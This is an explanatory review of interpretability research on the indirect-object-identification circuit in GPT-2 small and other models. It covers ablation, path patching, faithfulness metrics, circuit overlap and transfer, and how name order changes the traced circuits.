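# Replications of the indirect-object-identification circuit across prompt templates, language models and tasks

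## The original circuit and the ways to compare two circuits

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the recipient's name. The right answer here is "Mary", because John is the giver. GPT-2 small, a language model with roughly 120 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, gets this right almost every time. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. The 26 heads and their connections form a circuit, which is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behavior.

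The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, and no other circuit in a language model has been studied as much. Researchers have since looked for it in prompts with reordered or repeated names, in other languages, in larger models, and in a task about the colors of objects. They disagree about how much of it they found, partly because they measure the similarity between circuits differently. The answer matters because, as Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) point out in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, if a model handled each task in a different way, a complete collection of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself.

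### The task and the model's score

In the example, "Mary" is the indirect object (IO) and "John" is the subject (S). John appears twice. S1 is his first mention and S2 is his second. The last word of the prompt, "to", is the END position, where the model has to produce a name.

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, such as "After B and A went to the PLACE, B gave an OBJECT to". They filled the gaps with random choices from 100 English first names and a short list of everyday places and objects. Each filler is a single token, the unit of text that the model processes, so sentences from the same template line up position by position. Each template comes in two name orders. The indirect object comes first in the ABBA order ("Mary and John ... John"), and the subject comes first in the BABA order ("John and Mary ... John"). Later studies also use these templates.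 *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), for example, uses an equal mix of the two orders as its IOI dataset.

For every token in its vocabulary, the model produces a raw score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next. The logit difference is the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because much of the rest went to words that are neither name. The logit difference therefore measures the model's choice between the two names but not how it settles on producing a name at all.

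### Attention heads and the residual stream

GPT-2 small is a transformer with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. The notation "9.9" means layer 9, head 9. At every position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token at that position. Each head reads from the stream and adds its result back. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits.

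A head does two separable things. It determines where to attend by comparing a query vector, computed at the current position, with key vectors from the current position and each earlier one; a better match gets a larger share of attention. It then copies a transformed version of the information at the attended positions (the value) into the current position. Layers also contain MLPs, which process each position independently of the others.

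Because the outputs add up, a head in layer 3 can affect a head in layer 9 directly. The model therefore has many possible connections. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 of them in GPT-2 small.

### The 26 heads

According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit carries out a three-step algorithm:

1. Identify all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
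3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Seven classes of heads do the work.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Mainly attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | the word after S1 | S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | the word after S1 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO |
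| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | names |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | varies |

The processing starts at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend from there to the first "John" (S1) and output its position. The same information also arrives by a second route, in which previous token heads copy "John" onto the next word, "went", and induction heads at the second "John" then attend to "went". Researchers already knew induction heads as heads that continue a repeated pattern, raising the score of B after A B ... A. In the IOI circuit they instead signal that the name is a repeat and where S1 is. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads do this, and they say they lacked time for some checks they wanted to run on both the duplicate token and the induction heads. Three of the seven heads of these two types (0.10,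 5.8 and 5.9) have blurrier attention patterns than the others.

The S-inhibition heads carry the result to the end of the sentence. From END they place about half of their attention (0.51 on average) on S2, and what they copy from there changes the queries of the name mover heads, so that those attend less to John. Two kinds of information could do this. A token signal would amount to "avoid John", a position signal to "avoid the place where S1 stands". To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with their output on altered sentences. When the altered sentence had random names in the same places, only the position signal was still correct, and the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When the altered sentence had IO and S1 swapped, the token signal was correct and the position signal pointed to the wrong name; the difference fell to −0.99, so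 the model now preferred "John". With both signals inverted it fell to −3.16. A simple sum fits the results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

where each variable is 1 for a correct signal and −1 for an inverted one, and the token variable is 0 for an unrelated name. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name itself. That sits a little awkwardly with step 2 of the algorithm, which is about names and makes no mention of places. It also gives a reason to expect trouble when later experimenters move the names around.

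Name mover heads produce the answer. They attend from END to the indirect object with an average weight of 0.59 and raise the logit of whatever name they attend to. To test the copying separately, Wang and colleagues fed the representation of a name through the value-and-output part of each head and looked at which tokens the result promoted. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two negative name mover heads lower the logit of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging prevents large losses when the model is wrong.

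Surprisingly, disabling all three name mover heads at once did not destroy the behavior. The logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads, called backup name mover heads, took over the copying. The eight backup heads are the ones whose effect after the removal exceeded a threshold of 2%. Four resemble ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favors S1, and one attends to S2.

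MLPs do not appear in the circuit, and Wang and colleagues left them running in all the main experiments. They do matter, since knocking out every MLP after the first brought the logit difference down to −1.1.

### Mean ablation and path patching on one pair of sentences

The evidence for these roles comes from interventions, in which researchers change something inside the model and observe the effect on its answer. One such intervention uses the original sentence and a companion sentence with three unrelated names.

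- Original: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Companion: "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to"

The companion has the same grammar but no repeated name, and so no right answer.

Ablation replaces a component's output with an uninformative value. Zero is the crudest choice, but it is arbitrary, and later components may depend on the output's usual average. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation. To ablate head 9.9 at the word "to", they ran the model on many three-name sentences built from the same template, averaged the head's output at that position, and substituted this average for the real output while the model processed the original sentence. The average keeps information common to all the three-name sentences, such as the fact that a name belongs here, but removes what varies between them, namely which name appears and where. It also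 removes the information that a name appeared twice, because no name repeats in the three-name sentences. Averaging over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved that information.

A third option, resample ablation, replaces a component's output with its output on a single companion prompt instead of an average. Many authors call this activation patching.

Ablating a head affects everything downstream of it, but path patching replaces the signal along only one connection. It can test, for example, whether S-inhibition head 8.6 influences the query of name mover head 9.9.

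1. Run the model on both sentences and store every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence again. Hold every attention head at its stored value from the original, except 8.6, which gets its output from the companion. Let the MLPs recompute.
3. Record the query that 9.9 would have had in this run. Only the direct effect of 8.6 can have altered it, since all the other heads stood still.
4. Run the original sentence one last time, with the recorded query inserted into 9.9 and everything after it computed normally.
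5. Compare the logit difference with that of the untouched model, and average over at least 200 pairs of sentences.

A large drop in the logit difference means that the connection matters. Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backward. Patching from each head directly to the logits revealed the three name mover heads. It also revealed the two negative name mover heads, where patching raised the logit difference. Patching into the queries of the name mover heads revealed the four S-inhibition heads. Patching into the values of the S-inhibition heads revealed duplicate token and induction heads, and patching into the keys of the induction heads revealed the previous token heads.

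*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later developed the procedure into a general formalism for claims about where in a model a behavior arises. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of models trained in different languages, notes that path patching on its own only identifies important heads. To determine what a head does, researchers use attention patterns, copying tests and experiments like the one on position and token signals.

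### Estimating the importance of every connection at once

Path patching needs separate runs for every connection under test, which becomes expensive in large models. Many later studies use a faster approximation, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced. Its simpler forerunner, edge attribution patching, scores the connection from component u to component v as

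(z′ − z) · g

Here z is the output of u on the original sentence, z′ is its output on the companion, and g is the gradient, or how steeply the model's loss changes with the input of v. Multiplying the change in u's output by the gradient gives an estimate of the effect of patching. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate this effect for every connection in the model.

The slope may be flat at the original sentence even though the loss changes a lot on the way to the companion, in which case this method scores the connection near zero and wrongly leaves it out of the circuit. EAP-IG therefore averages the slope over several points (five, in Hanna and colleagues' experiments) on a straight line between the numerical representations of the two sentences. Researchers then keep the highest-scoring connections, for example the top 5%, and call the result the circuit.

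On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found circuits that reproduced the model's behavior at least as well as those found by the simpler method. IOI was one of its weaker cases. Scored by logit difference, its IOI circuits leveled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits found by real patching quickly passed 80%. When two EAP-IG circuits for IOI are compared, either or both may therefore be incomplete.

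### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit in three ways. Here, M is the whole model, C is the circuit with everything outside it mean-ablated, and F is the average logit difference.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the model's performance. "Interpretability in the Wild" measures it as the gap between the model's score, F(M), and the circuit's score, F(C). F(M) is 3.56 and the gap is 0.46, so the circuit alone scores 3.10, or 87% of the model's score.

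A circuit can get a perfect score on that test and still leave out part of the mechanism. For example, if a model ran two identical sub-circuits side by side, finding just one would be enough. The second criterion, completeness, therefore requires the circuit and the model to behave alike even after any set K of heads is removed from both. There are far too many sets to try them all. The gap between the circuit and the model stayed small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a greedy search for bad cases found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete, but these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation, so it was unclear what was missing.

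Minimality requires that the circuit contain no superfluous heads. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal made that head's contribution visible. With all four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24. Restoring only head 8.10 raised it to 1.01, and restoring only head 7.3 raised it to 0.43. Every head passed the test, although the least important backup heads contribute only about 1% of the original logit difference.

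For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit from just 13 of the heads, leaving out the negative heads, the backup heads and those with less clear roles. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, and it did poorly only on the completeness test. So two quite different lists of heads can both count as faithful, even for one model and one set of prompts.

### Three ways to compute faithfulness

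Later authors have mostly stopped using the plain difference. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the ratio F(C)/F(M). On a new set of 200 prompts, they got 3.119/3.484, or 0.895, for the original circuit. Ratios are easier to compare across tasks than differences, but using one assumes that a logit difference of zero is the natural zero point of the scale.

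The third version makes the bottom explicit. It takes the empty circuit, ∅, which is the model with everything ablated, and computes

(F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Hanna and colleagues use this form, as do Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, and 0 means that it does only as well as the empty circuit. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out heads that work against the right answer, and it falls below 0 if the circuit does worse than the empty circuit.

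The choice of companion sentence affects the faithfulness score. If the companion uses three unrelated names, the empty circuit scores Mary and John about equally, so F(∅) is about 0 and the formula gives the ordinary ratio of 0.87. If the companion instead swaps the roles of Mary and John, the empty circuit scores the wrong name higher by 3.56. Faithfulness would then be 6.66/7.12, or 0.94, if the circuit still scored 3.10, though in practice that score would probably shift as well. Mueller and colleagues also argue that the companion largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, the circuit has to score the right name above a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name.

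*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed how much these choices matter for the IOI circuit by keeping the circuit fixed and varying the test. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially, to a median well over 100% in the version that best matches the original hypothesis. Using values from a single companion prompt instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every position in the sentence instead of only at those outside the circuit. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a higher figure than averaging first, as Wang and colleagues had done. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. The familiar 87% therefore depends on the test as well as the circuit, and percentages from two studies are comparable only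 if both ablated in the same way.

Tests of a circuit also differ in which connections they leave active. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the connections that the search selected, from source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. Source-level evaluation is the common choice. In the paper's experiments on a copying task, it raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

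### Overlap of heads and of connections

The most direct way to compare two circuits is to count what they share. Suppose that searches on two different sets of prompts each return ten connections, and six of these are in both circuits. The overlap is six out of ten, or 60%. The Jaccard index, also called intersection over union, divides the shared items by all the items found in either circuit. There are 14 of those (six shared and four unique to each circuit), so the index for the same two circuits is 6/14, or 0.43.

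Measures of overlap differ more when the circuits are unequal in size. If one circuit had 10 connections, the other had 30, and they shared six, the overlap would be 60% of the smaller circuit and 20% of the larger one, with a Jaccard index of 6/34, or 0.18. Merullo and colleagues report that two tasks share 25 of 32 heads, but acknowledge that they have no exact way to quantify overlap.

The measured overlap between two circuits is higher when counting heads than when counting connections. Nainani and colleagues count 26 heads and 110 connections in the IOI circuit. For prompts with one additional mention of the indirect object, they found a circuit with the same heads and connections plus ten more connections, so the overlap is 100% for heads and 92% for connections. The gap can be much wider. Across the tasks that Hanna and colleagues compared, every pair of circuits had a Jaccard index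 of at least 0.25 for components, but the index for connections was often between 0.05 and 0.15. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports the same pattern in a much larger model, Gemma-3-12B, where the circuits for every pair of tasks it compares use the same components but route information between them differently.

A Jaccard index needs a baseline. Two random sets of 26 heads out of 144 would share between four and five heads on average, for an index of about 0.10, which is easily exceeded. The overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks is a stricter baseline. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including IOI, in five models. Using EAP-IG at the level of heads and MLPs, they found an average Jaccard index of 0.56 between the circuits of two different tasks. Disabling another task's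 circuit reduced performance on a task about as much as disabling its own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. When they kept the task fixed and changed the search method, the index was only 0.23. Much of the overlap between tasks came from MLPs that seem to serve every task, so the index for attention heads alone may well be lower. An index of 0.5 between two IOI variants would nevertheless be weak evidence for a shared mechanism unless circuits for unrelated tasks in the same model, found by the same method, overlap clearly less.

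### Transfer

Researchers can take the circuit found on one set of prompts and run it on another, instead of counting shared parts. The circuit transfers if it stays faithful on the new prompts. This test reuses only the list of connections to keep, and the model processes the new prompts from scratch.

A transferred circuit's faithfulness score needs adjusting, because even a circuit found on the new prompts (the native circuit) is rarely perfect on them. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) divides the transferred circuit's faithfulness by the native circuit's, so scores of 0.6 and 0.8 give 0.75. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, instead subtract the transferred circuit's score from the native circuit's. To avoid mistaking noise for a difference, they count a failure only when the shortfall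 is larger than the variation from resampling the test prompts.

Circuits that overlap more usually transfer better. In Hanna and colleagues' comparison of tasks in GPT-2 small, the correlation between overlap and transfer was 0.86 for components and 0.83 for connections, but most of that comes from the extremes, and overlap in the middle range predicts little about transfer. For example, the circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") and the circuit for naming a capital's country have a Jaccard index of 0.58 for components. The category circuit reaches a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reaches only 0.2 on categories. A symmetrical measure of overlap can't show this difference because it gives the same value in both directions. The difference is probably because the category circuit is much larger, and a large circuit is more likely to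 include whatever another task needs.

Successful transfer does not prove that there is one mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit on an even mixture of two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness score of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks appear to use different mechanisms. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, and nearly all of its connections were also in at least one of the two separate circuits. A search over mixed prompts can therefore return a circuit that combines two mechanisms and still has high faithfulness. The standard IOI dataset is also a mixture, with two name orders and 15 templates.

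### Four senses of "same mechanism"

When researchers write that a model uses the same mechanism on two prompts, they may mean any of four things.

A claim that two circuits are the same may mean that they contain the same attention heads. This is the easiest version of the claim to check and to satisfy. It makes sense only within a single model, because head 9.9 of GPT-2 small has no special relation to head 9.9 of any other model.

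Saying that two circuits have the same connections is a stricter claim, since it requires that the heads also pass information along the same routes. This requirement may be too strict. Makou and colleagues found circuits with different connections that did the same computation as far as their tests could detect, so two circuits that share few connections may still compute the same thing.

Two circuits have the same roles if their heads do the same things. In the IOI circuit, one head detects the repeated name, another steers attention away from it, and a third copies the remaining name. Different heads can play the same role, so this is the natural way to compare models of different sizes. Merullo and colleagues used it when they identified the IOI circuit's classes of heads again in GPT-2 medium. However, a role is a researcher's description, and a loose description fits many heads. The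 same head can also have different roles on different inputs. For example, heads 5.5 and 6.9 continue the pattern on random repeated text but point to a name in IOI.

In the most demanding sense, two circuits are the same if their heads receive the same signals from one another. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) defines these signals using the matrix that determines how strongly a head attends from one token to another. It splits this matrix into separate directions, each a possible channel of communication. The part of an earlier component's output that lies along one of these directions counts as a signal if it belongs to a small set of such parts whose removal would stop the head from attending to that token. Two prompts use the same mechanism to the extent that the same components send signals along the same directions,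 which the paper measures with a Jaccard index over pairs of connection and direction.

For one pair of prompts, the circuits can match in some of the four senses and differ in others. In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 copies the indirect object to the output whether the sentence names Mary or John first, so the head and its role are the same. According to Franco and colleagues, the signals that direct its attention to the right name differ markedly between the two cases.

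## Swapping the order of the two names

Exchanging the first two names in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" turns an ABBA sentence into a BABA sentence. The words and the answer, "Mary", stay the same. The three-step algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed does not use the order of the names, so a model that followed it literally would treat the two sentences alike.

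In the original analysis, Wang and colleagues also averaged their results over both name orders, so their 26 heads describe the mixture. Pooling is still common. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same circuit on prompts from the 15 templates in both orders and found a faithfulness of 0.956 under mean ablation. The circuit chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but it reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. Errors are so rare (225 in one test set of 26,000 prompts) that they barely affect the average. A difference between the two name orders would affect it more, because each order makes up a large part of the prompts, but that difference can't be detected from a single average either.

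### What the position signal encodes

Wang and colleagues found the first evidence of a difference between the two name orders in 2022. When they replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with their output on a sentence that had the two names (IO and S1) in the opposite order, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. The signal these heads send to the name mover heads in one order therefore leads to the wrong name in the other.

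In all six tested combinations of position and token signals, the position signal determined which name scored higher, and the token signal only changed the margin. The position signal seems to come from the duplicate token and induction heads. Altering the position signal in the output of those heads caused at least 88% of the drop that came from altering it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name without moving it had less than 8% of that effect.

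The meaning of "position" is less clear here. When Wang and colleagues patched in signals from sentences with longer openings, the logit difference hardly changed (3.56 before, 3.57 after), so the signal does not encode the absolute position of S1. They expected the signal to encode the distance between S1 and S2, but left the question open. Their test kept both that distance and the order of the names constant, so the signal could encode either one.

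The distinction affects whether ABBA and BABA share a mechanism. If the signal is a distance, the model could handle both orders the same way, by looking back the indicated number of tokens from S2 and avoiding the name there. The distance does not reveal the order, since S1 is eight tokens before S2 both in "When John and Mary went to the store, John" and in "When Mary and John got a drink at the store, John". But if the signal indicates whether the first or second name was repeated, the model has to recognize the order.

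Later researchers mostly adopted the second reading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the main part of the signal as an instruction not to attend to the first name, or not to attend to the second, which amounts to detecting whether a prompt is ABBA or BABA. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, say more specifically that the signal depends on whether the repeated name comes before or after the word "and".

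### An early comparison of two sentences

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Ideally each entry, called a feature, has one recognizable meaning. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained such dictionaries for GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features each, and used them to trace the circuit for each name order separately. They noted that earlier work had not distinguished the two orders.

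They found much the same heads in both cases, but the features these heads carried differed. Of the ten heads they name, seven are among the 26 in the original circuit, while 3.2, 4.1 and 7.6 are not.

In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the token "Mary" activates a feature for an entity that follows "and". The second "John" activates an induction feature, which encodes that "and" came after the first "John". At the final "to", another feature uses this information to search for the entity after "and". The name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it.

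Searching for the entity after "and" can't work when Mary comes first. In the ABBA sentence, "Mary" instead activates a feature for an entity likely to be the main topic of a text. The repeated "John" suppresses the search for the entity after "and", and the final "to" retrieves the main entity, Mary.

The two routes are asymmetric because GPT-2 small processes text from left to right. When it reaches "Mary" in the BABA sentence, it has already processed "John and", so it can mark "Mary" as the second of a pair. In the ABBA sentence it has processed only "When", and nothing at that position can indicate that another name is coming. Wang and colleagues would have missed this difference because they did not study the keys of the name mover heads. They assumed that the indirect object comes too early for its key to contain much information about the task, which is a better assumption for ABBA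 than for BABA.

Ge and colleagues write that the two circuits consist of completely different features. But according to their appendix, the features for "John", "and" and "Mary", for words that usually precede an entity, and for the token after "John" play the same role in both sentences. The bigger problem is that they studied only one sentence per order, so it's impossible to tell whether the name order made the difference or whether any two prompts would differ as much. They call their interpretation non-rigorous and warn that it might not generalize to other inputs.

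### Tracing a circuit from one prompt

That question requires circuits for many individual prompts, and Franco and colleagues developed a method for obtaining them, called ACC++ (ACC stands for attention-causal communication). It explains why a head attends to the token that it does. The starting point is the head's attention score, the number that determines how strongly it attends from token d to token s:

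score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

Here x_d and x_s are the contents of the residual stream at the two tokens, and Ω is the head's query-key matrix, which combines the weights that form its queries and keys. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into simple parts. For a head in GPT-2 small there are 64 of them:

score = Σₖ (x_d · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · x_s)

Each part k has a direction uₖ on the query side, a direction vₖ on the key side and a strength σₖ. The part raises the score if the stream at d has a large component along uₖ and the stream at s has a matching component along vₖ.

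ACC++ then looks for the contributions that the head's attention depended on. For example, head 9.9 attends from the final "to" to "Kelly" in the sentence "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to".

1. Split the residual stream at "to" into the outputs of all earlier components.
2. Split each output further into its parts along the 64 query-side directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
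3. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention on "Kelly".
4. Remove the candidate with the highest estimate, recompute the attention, and continue down the list until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.
5. Do the same on the key side. Here the method removes a candidate from every token that 9.9 could attend to, because these tokens compete for attention.
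6. Repeat the procedure for the attention heads that sent the signals, then for the heads that sent signals to those, until none are left.

The estimate in step 3 has to account for the competition between tokens. A candidate that raises the scores of "Kelly" and "Jack" equally doesn't shift 9.9's attention from one to the other. ACC++ therefore credits a candidate only for raising the score of "Kelly" by more than the attention-weighted average increase over all tokens. Like EAP-IG, it averages this credit over a path, which here takes all the scores from zero to their actual values.

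The threshold in step 4 is k/d, where d is the number of tokens the head can attend to. Franco and colleagues set k to 2.5 for English prompts. With 14 tokens, evenly spread attention would be 0.07 per token and the threshold would be 0.18.

Path patching and EAP-IG need a companion sentence, but ACC++ needs only one run of the model on one prompt, so its scores don't depend on what a researcher substitutes for the missing components. On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the average circuit had 85 nodes and 154 connections, compared with 205 and 639 for an earlier version of the method. Removing the signals that ACC++ selected affected the model's performance on IOI much more than removing random ones. However, the method accounts only for attention. If a signal comes from an MLP, the trace stops there and doesn't show what caused the signal.

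### Two name orders and fifteen wordings

Franco and colleagues used the 15 original wordings in both name orders, with 100 prompts for each of the 30 combinations (3,000 in all). They traced a circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly, so the comparison excludes the model's errors, which Zhang and colleagues found very hard to reproduce.

They represented each circuit as a set of items, each pairing a connection with the direction it used. GPT-2 small has 658,944 possible items, compared with 10,296 connections and 156 heads and MLPs. The distance between two circuits is 1 minus their Jaccard index. If head 8.6 sends a signal to head 9.9 in two prompts but along different directions, this measure counts two unshared items, while comparing only heads or connections would show no difference. A clustering procedure then merged the closest circuits into groups, and the closest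 groups into larger ones, without using information about name order or wording.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group, and neither group divided clearly by wording. Across 15 wordings, swapping the names changed the circuit more than rewriting the sentence did, which is evidence Ge and colleagues did not have.

The circuits in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, instead formed many small groups that matched the wordings, with little sign of a division by name order.

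The appendix reports a result for Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google, that fits neither pattern. ABBA and BABA prompts tended to separate, but the boundary was blurred, and several groups mixed both name orders and wordings. Franco and colleagues suggest that this model is sensitive to finer details of the prompt than the two they varied. Even the circuits for two wordings whose groups overlapped shared only some of their signals. Head 5.0 received almost identical query-side signals in both circuits, but the signals to heads 1.4 and 8.1 had little or no similarity between the two.

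### Head 9.9 in both orders

To find out how the two groups in GPT-2 small differed, Franco and colleagues chose the most typical circuit from each, the one with the smallest average distance to the others in its group. For every head, they summed the incoming signals in each circuit and compared the two sums by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

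Many heads received similar signals in both orders, and the signals to head 5.9 matched almost perfectly. In some cases, the similar signals went to different heads, as when the query-side signals to head 3.2 in the BABA circuit closely resembled those to head 4.7 in the ABBA circuit. Head 9.9 copies the indirect object in both orders, but its query-side signals had a negative similarity between the two orders, and its key-side signals had a similarity near zero.

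In the typical BABA prompt, the one about Jack and Kelly, four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 writes the same feature into the final "to", and 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. Here 8.6 seems to direct 9.9 towards one name, rather than away from the other as the term "S-inhibition head" suggests. With only two names in the sentence, 9.9 would attend to "Kelly" either way.

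The feature also responds to entities other than people. The texts that activate it most strongly include computer code in which a variable *y* follows *x* and a passage that mentions the proteins IRS-1 and IRS-2. It closely resembles the feature for an entity after "and" that Ge and colleagues had found with a different method.

The typical ABBA prompt was "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". Justin is the first item rather than the second, and the signals that lead head 9.9 to attend to him are more general. Their descriptions include a token that completes a sequence and tokens in parallel structures that repeat or mirror an earlier element. These descriptions match the earlier study's "main topic" feature less well.

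Both orders share one part of the process. Five MLPs and head 0.8 mark "Justin" as a proper noun, "to" carries a matching signal, and this match increases the attention from heads 9.9 and 10.0. In the BABA prompt, the same five MLPs mark "Kelly" as a proper noun, and the heads that produce the "second item" signal also use the mark from the first of these MLPs.

### Whether different signals mean different mechanisms

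Franco and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object by distinct mechanisms in the two orders. But even a single mechanism would need somewhat different signals, because a head has to attend to the first name in one order and the second name in the other. The negative similarity at head 9.9 could mean that a single variable, such as "first or second", takes opposite values in the two orders.

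The clustering result is harder to explain in this way. An item consists of a connection and a direction, with no plus or minus sign. If the ABBA and BABA circuits used the same connections and directions with opposite values, they would have the same items and should end up in one group. The clean split therefore suggests that the model uses partly different channels. The near-zero similarity on the key side also suggests this, as does the fact that the first name can't carry a "first of two" mark before the second appears.

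The threshold is one possible source of error. Franco and colleagues plotted how attention is distributed and chose the point where unusually strong attention begins, between k = 1.5 and k = 2.5. They call this a heuristic and leave a principled rule to future work. A lower value makes the circuits larger. The threshold is unlikely to have caused the split in GPT-2 small, because swapping two one-token names does not change the length of the sentence, so the threshold at each position is the same in both orders. Different wordings have different lengths and therefore different thresholds, which might contribute to the groups in Pythia-160M, but GPT-2 small had the same variation in length and did not group by wording.

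The groups in Pythia-160M may also reflect small differences in wording rather than separate mechanisms. Franco and colleagues compared typical circuits for "working at the store" and "commuting to the station" and found them highly similar, with most heads receiving the same signals. One notable difference involved the additional "to" in the second sentence. Head 4.5, which handles the repeated name in both sentences, also responded to this repeated "to". The model seems to apply the same operation again because the sentence has another repeated word.

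Franco and colleagues also clustered the circuits by heads and MLPs alone and by connections alone, and the name orders and wordings generally separated better as the measure became finer. We would expect this if the same heads carry different signals. A split into two groups shows that circuits from different orders are further apart than circuits from the same order, but they may still have much in common, and in GPT-2 small many of the signals recur in both orders. We also can't infer from the split whether a coarser circuit will work in both orders. Rai and colleagues found that transfer between ABBA and BABA in larger models ranges from nearly complete to poor.

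The verbal descriptions are the weakest part of the evidence. In the standard procedure, one language model reads the 40 texts where a signal is strongest and writes a short description. Another model then judges whether the description fits each of 40 examples, half from the strongest texts and half chosen at random. The median accuracy was 0.70 for GPT-2 small, 0.65 for Pythia-160M and 0.60 for Gemma-2 2B, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In a statistical test, the descriptions did better than chance for 63%, 50% and 31% of signals respectively.

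For the comparison of head 9.9, Franco and colleagues used a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, to write the descriptions, and did not put it through the full scoring procedure. They also used Claude to help reduce the traced circuits to the paths shown in their diagrams. They call the interpretations suggestive rather than conclusive. Wrong labels would undermine the explanation of what the two mechanisms are, but would not affect the clusters or the similarity scores, which come from the model's weights and activations.

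### What averaging over positions hides

Most automatic searches would not have found this difference, because they add up each connection's scores across the whole sentence. They then keep or drop the connection at every position, even if it matters at S2 but not at "store". *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two errors that result.

- **Cancellation:** A connection that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another has a total of 0. It ranks below a connection with a total of 2, although it may be the most important one in the model.
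- **Overestimation:** A connection that scores 2 at a single position ranks below one that scores 1.5 at each of two positions.

They measured both errors for IOI in GPT-2 small by ranking the connections with and without each error. For cancellation, 17.1% of the top 1% of connections changed, compared with 3.9% when the same ranking was repeated on different samples of prompts. For overestimation, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

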